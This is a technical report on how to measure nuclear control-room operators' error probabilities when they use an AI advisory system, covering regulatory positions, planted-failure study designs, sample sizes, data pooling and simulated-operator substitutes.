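Using a language model to produce the HEP adds another risk. Hildebrandt (2026) warns in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* that unconstrained use of these models can lead to unsupported assumptions about the plant and "plausible but unreviewed quantification". A second analyst has weeks to find such a mistake in an ordinary risk assessment, but during an accident nobody has time to review the HEP before the system acts on it.

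The simulated operator could be more useful before an accident than during one. In the shutdown procedures, it revealed a sequence of 11 consecutive interactions needed just to move between screens. A designer can shorten that sequence without knowing the exact human error probability.

### What regulators have said

By late 2026, regulators had taken positions on AI in nuclear plants but had not settled how to estimate error probabilities for operators who use it. The NRC now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. According to its *Super Intelligence* page, the change follows an executive order of September 29, 2026, and the new term refers to the same systems.

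In a page last reviewed on November 5, 2026, the NRC describes its existing framework as generally sufficient for AI systems, with some areas that may need clearer guidance. This conclusion comes from an assessment, published in October 2024, of the NRC's regulations and more than 500 of its regulatory guides. Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors engineering among the gaps the assessment identified. The conclusion is about the rules that plants have to follow, so it doesn't establish that an HEP estimated before the AI adviser was introduced is still valid.

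In the UK, ONR (2026) published the findings of a seven-month project in which regulators and industry examined AI together before its wider use. The project covered computer vision and data classification, not advice to control room operators. The Adelard report, which deals more directly with operators, recommends analyzing the whole system, including the people, before the AI component. It expects that operators may have to supervise the AI and recognize when it is malfunctioning. No existing HEP covers this new task.

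The most specific statement is in a joint paper that ONR published with the US and Canadian regulators in September 2024, which uses the example of an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions. No specific standard covers such a system, so the regulators would expect the plant to find the closest existing standards and analyze where they don't fit. They also warn that operators may stop monitoring an AI that usually works well, and so not be an effective backup when it fails. An analyst who reuses the HEP for unaided operators to estimate how often they would miss the AI's mistakes is assuming that they will keep monitoring it.

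## Measuring operators together with the advisory system

When an old HEP no longer applies to a task, evaluators have to observe operators doing that task with the adviser running. Testing the software alone can measure its accuracy, but not how operators respond to its mistakes. Morey and colleagues concluded from their nursing experiment, summarized in Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), that evaluators should at minimum test people and AI together and include cases the AI handles badly as well as cases it handles well. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the same researchers warn against averaging the results, because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

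*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, an older experiment on simulated process control, provides a template. It compared people who had no aid with people who first completed several trials with a perfect aid, which then, without warning, either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. A study with a single "AI failure" condition would have combined these two effects.

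### Choosing the tasks and conditions

The first tasks to study are those that could change the risk result most. In James Chang's feed-and-bleed estimate, the HEP for the whole event is 0.019. If an adviser made crews ten times as likely to miss the loss of cooling, the total would rise to about 0.13, compared with 0.05 if it made them ten times as likely to decide wrongly. The plant should therefore start by studying whether crews notice the loss of cooling, particularly when the software misses it. A task doesn't need a study if the overall risk would be acceptable even with an HEP of 1 for that task.

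Crews then perform the chosen tasks under four conditions.

| Condition | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| No adviser | Unaided error probability on the same simulator |
| Right advice | How many errors remain when the software works |
| Wrong advice | How often crews follow it or make another error |
| Adviser running but silent about a real fault | How often crews miss or misdiagnose the fault |

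The study needs unaided crews even if the plant already has an unaided HEP. Otherwise a difference between the old and new simulators, or between two sets of coders, could look like an effect of the adviser.

The same crews can work both with and without the adviser, which removes differences between crews from the comparison. Half of them should start with the adviser and half without it, because crews improve with practice. Each condition should run as a separate block. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classified shapes with a reliable aid, an unreliable aid or no aid. On difficult tasks, valid cues made them clearly more efficient when they worked under one condition at a time, but less so when the conditions changed at random. Blocks are also closer to real work, because operators normally have the same adviser for a whole shift.

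### Planting failures without making crews suspicious

Wrong advice is rare, so researchers have to plant it, and doing so is the hardest part of the design. Crews that repeatedly see the adviser fail will start to check everything, and the study will then underestimate how often ordinary crews follow bad advice. If the adviser fails as rarely as it does in real operation, crews behave naturally, but the study yields almost no cases of wrong advice.

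Several studies suggest that the suspicion is a real problem. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) combined results on how people respond to abnormal events in flight and found that people's chance of detecting an event depended partly on whether they expected it. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had seen. They report that bad experiences with the aid had the stronger effects.

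Suppose researchers want 40 cases of wrong advice, the adviser is normally wrong 1.5 percent of the time, and each crew can diagnose 20 faults in the study.

| Design | Crews needed for 40 cases | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at the real rate | About 133 | Too expensive |
| Four failures per crew | 10 | Crews learn to distrust the adviser |
| One failure per crew, at the end | 40 | Needs crews from several plants |

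The best of these designs gives each crew one late failure, after 19 correct diagnoses, when the crew has no special reason to doubt the twentieth. A typical SACADA scenario had 12 to 15 crews, so 40 crews would require about three plants that use the same adviser. Testing silence on a separate set of crews would require about six.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment that suggests a way to avoid the doubling. During training, some of the 24 participants experienced faults that the aid missed, and the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced misses later made fewer errors of omission, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. If this holds for control-room crews, researchers could get both measurements from the same 40 crews by having the aid miss a fault first and give a wrong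 diagnosis later. The reverse order is riskier because nobody has shown that crews respond to a missed fault in the same way after a wrong diagnosis. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate effect on how often people follow wrong diagnoses. As a check, a few crews should therefore get the wrong diagnosis without the earlier miss.

Even 19 right diagnoses may be too few. With an adviser that is wrong 1.5 percent of the time, an operator would see about 66 right diagnoses, on average, before the first wrong one. Operators' trust may still be growing after 19, and the study would then underestimate the HEP for wrong advice. To reduce this risk, crews could use the adviser in ordinary training for several months before the test.

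A plant with few crews could stage one adviser failure per crew in each year's training. Fourteen crews would provide 42 cases in three years, but the developer would probably have changed the software by then, and the later cases would come from crews that had already seen it fail. Crews also talk to each other, so even if researchers use several different faults and complete the sessions quickly, the last crews may have heard that the adviser gives a wrong answer at the end of the session.

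### How many trials are enough

For a proportion *p* estimated from *n* independent trials, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

If crews err in 16 of 40 cases of wrong advice, the estimated error probability is 0.40 with a margin of about 0.15, so the true value probably lies between 0.25 and 0.55. Halving the margin takes 160 cases. Splitting the 40 cases equally between software flaws and faulty sensors leaves a margin of about 0.21 for each.

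Whether a margin of 0.15 is good enough depends on the decision. In the earlier invented example, unaided operators had an HEP of 0.02, right advice reduced it to 0.004, and the advice was wrong 1.5 percent of the time. The aided HEP is 0.0077 if the error probability after wrong advice is 0.25, and 0.012 if it is 0.55. Both are below 0.02, so 40 trials are enough to show that the adviser helps, if the other inputs are right. They aren't enough to settle the risk from an accident in which a faulty sensor always makes the advice wrong, because the crew's HEP is then the error probability after wrong advice, which is known only to within 0.15.

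The formula also requires independent trials. If ten crews each contribute four cases and the correlation within a crew is 0.3, the 40 cases are equivalent to only 21 independent ones, and the margin grows from 0.15 to 0.21. This is a second reason to prefer one failure per crew.

Measuring the benefit of correct advice takes more data, because errors are rare with or without it. Researchers need about 720 diagnoses in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the HEP from 0.02 to 0.004. Each of the 40 crews completes 19 diagnoses with correct advice before the planted failure, for a total of 760, so this warm-up can provide the data for the advised condition. Because diagnoses by the same crew are correlated, these will be worth fewer than 760 independent ones, and the unaided condition needs as many again.

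### Recording whether crews saw, checked and followed the advice

An error count alone doesn't show how an adviser's mistake got past the crew. For each case, coders should record whether the operator saw the advice, whether they checked it against other information before acting, and whether they followed it.

Suppose that in 40 cases of wrong advice, 38 operators see the advice and 16 follow it. Ten of the 16 never looked at the reading that would have revealed the mistake. The other six looked at it and followed the advice anyway. Putting the reading on the first screen might help the ten but would do little for the six.

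Software logs can show that somebody opened a screen, but not that they understood it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people followed wrong advice although they had opened enough information to tell that it was wrong. Coders therefore also need to listen to what the crew says about the reading, or ask them about it immediately after the session.

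Different measures of checking can also give conflicting results. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI system, measured time, clicks and pages visited. In the first task, people who had heard about possible system errors spent an average of 121 seconds on one level of the information, compared with 234 seconds in the control group, but they clicked slightly more often. Both differences may be due to chance, because people varied so much within each group.

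Coders should count acceptance separately for right and wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's recommended maneuver 75.3 percent of the time when it was right and 56.6 percent of the time when it was wrong. A single acceptance rate would hide both how often they followed wrong advice and their partial ability to recognize it.

Researchers can find out whether advice changed someone's mind by asking for an answer before showing the advice, as *What is Human in Judgment?* did. But control-room operators who have to commit to a diagnosis first are doing a different task, and probably a safer one, so the main study should leave this step out unless the plant intends to require it in operation.

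Operators' impressions are a poor substitute for these records. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by the nonprofit METR in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20 percent faster.

### Combining old and new data

A study with an adviser will produce far fewer trials than the plant's old database. It is tempting to pool the two, but the old crews worked without the adviser. A compromise is to discount the old data by multiplying both the errors and the opportunities by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimate becomes

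HEP = (0.5 + *w* × old errors + new errors) / (1 + *w* × old trials + new trials)

Suppose that crews made 8 errors in 2,000 old trials and 3 errors in 60 new ones.

| Weight of the old data | Old data count as | Estimated HEP | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0.057 | 0.018 to 0.11 |
| 0.03 | 0.24 errors in 60 trials | 0.031 | 0.010 to 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 errors in 200 trials | 0.016 | 0.006 to 0.031 |
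| 1 | 8 errors in 2,000 trials | 0.0056 | 0.0032 to 0.0085 |

The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, and their intervals don't overlap. The choice of weight therefore affects the estimate more than sampling error does, and none of the intervals includes the uncertainty about the weight. Even a weight of one-tenth gives the old data more than three times the influence of the new data.

Analysts should choose the weight for the old data before they see the new results, and justify it by comparing the task before and after the change. If the steps, information, time and checks are nearly the same, a high weight may be reasonable. They should then test whether the two sets of data are compatible. If the old rate of 0.004 still applied, crews would make three or more errors in only about one in 500 studies of 60 trials. The task in this example has therefore almost certainly changed, and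 the analyst should use the new data alone or give the old data very little weight.

The test is much weaker at confirming the old rate. If crews had made no errors in the 60 new trials, the old rate would fit well, but so would an HEP several times as high. The weight given to the old data would matter less, though, because the estimate would be 0.008 without those data and 0.004 with all of them.

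Old trials without an adviser deserve no weight in estimating how often crews follow wrong advice, because they contain no cases of it. They are most useful for the unaided condition.

### Students, virtual operators and simulated crews

Forty licensed crews are hard to get, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Each substitute is useful only for the kinds of behavior that researchers have checked against the behavior of real operators.

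Students are the most familiar substitute. Early in Idaho National Laboratory's SHEEP program, Park and colleagues compared 20 students on the Rancor simulator with 20 operators and the full-scope HuREX data. All three groups made errors in 0.6 to 0.9 percent of their opportunities overall, but the results varied widely by task. When participants had to keep adjusting equipment as the plant responded, the students' rate of wrong actions was almost 60 times that of the full-scope crews. Students are good for finding confusing displays before a plant spends money on licensed crews, but their rate of following wrong advice shouldn't go into a risk assessment.

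HUNTER (Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability) is a virtual operator from the same laboratory. It works through written procedures on a simulated plant, and factors such as stress can change its speed or make it skip steps. Boring, Ulrich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Virtual Human in the Loop (VHITL)* that it follows a script and doesn't use machine learning. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) reports validating it against empirical data for a simple and a complex version of a steam generator tube rupture.

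*Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter test. Researchers adjust HUNTER to match human data from one accident, such as a loss of feedwater, then use it to predict performance in another and compare the prediction with what operators did. HUNTER's great advantage is speed. Linked to Rancor, it can run a 20-minute scenario 500 times in less than a minute, while a full-scope simulator would need 167 hours.

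HUNTER could show that an adviser's shortened procedure skips a necessary step, or that checking the advice takes longer than the crew has. It is much less suited to estimating how often operators believe a wrong diagnosis. Judging an adviser often involves making decisions without a procedure and communicating with other operators, but the timing data that Park and colleagues analyzed include neither, because they come from people working alone with procedures. Boring and colleagues recommend using HUNTER to pick scenarios for human trials, which they call the "gold standard".

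A narrower model may help with the first step, noticing the advice. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested a model of visual attention against combined data on pilots who failed to notice unexpected events. A similar model could predict whether a busy operator would notice a button light up, though somebody would first have to validate it on control-room displays.

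The newest substitute is a crew of language models. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of one model the roles of crew members at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and fed them events from each accident. A run passed if the crew's behavior met a set of criteria based on the historical record. Ten of 23 valid runs passed for Three Mile Island, and 10 of 19 for Chernobyl.

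The best-looking result is that the simulated Three Mile Island crews in the passing runs took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach the right diagnosis, compared with 138 for the real crew. This agreement is partly due to another AI agent, the "moderator", which read every round and sent hidden corrections to crew members who strayed from their historical roles, including any who reasoned their way to a better answer too early. Without these corrections, the simulated crews tended to solve the problem sooner than the real crew did.

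The measure closest to an HEP, the proportion of procedural decisions that were wrong, performed worst. It ranged from 0 to 100 percent between runs of the same accident and accounted for every failed run. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which was done by a separate agent running on the same language model, and not to the crews' behavior. Both test cases are disasters, which is a larger problem that even perfect scoring wouldn't fix. A simulated crew that always failed could do well on them, so they can't show whether it would fail as often as real crews. Neither crew had an AI adviser.

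Language models can also look up HEPs instead of simulating operators. In *KRAIL*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used one to estimate base probabilities from the NRC's IDHEAS-DATA collection. They tested it on cases that a language model and experts had prepared from the same collection, so the test measures how well the system retrieves existing numbers. Those numbers can't replace measurements of operators working with an adviser.

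### When to measure again

A new version of the AI model should always prompt a review. AI Frontiers warns that a patch can introduce new weaknesses while fixing old ones. As an easy first step, the plant can run recorded faults through both versions and compare the advice. If the new version gives different answers, sounds more confident or fails on different faults, crews need to repeat at least the affected scenarios. Identical answers on old recordings are reassuring, but they provide little evidence about how the new version handles other faults.

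A changed interface can matter even if the model stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Moving the list of alternative diagnoses behind another button, letting operators accept advice with one press, or changing who is accountable for a wrong decision is therefore reason enough to doubt the old acceptance rates.

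Changes in training are easier to overlook because the control room looks the same. A plant may cut back on practice in unaided diagnosis, hire operators who have never worked without the adviser, or start showing crews examples of the adviser's mistakes. The first two changes could raise the HEP when the adviser fails, and the third might lower it. Given Bahner and colleagues' results, the plant shouldn't assume that practice with faults the adviser misses also protects crews against its wrong diagnoses.

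Behavior can also drift without any deliberate change, so the plant should keep tracking how often operators accept the advice and how often they check it first. Suppose that operators accepted 180 of 200 recommendations when the adviser was new and 194 of 200 a year later. Chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. If later investigation shows that only 186 of the second 200 were right, operators must have accepted at least 8 of the 14 wrong ones, which is more than half.

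A new measurement is also needed when operators start accepting advice less often, because they may have begun to reject good advice after a few false alarms. Plants could collect much of this information from ordinary training if they recorded the sessions automatically, as Petkov plans to do at Kozloduy. The recordings would have to include what the adviser displayed and when, since measurements of the plant alone can't show whether an operator opened the right valve because of the advice or in spite of it.
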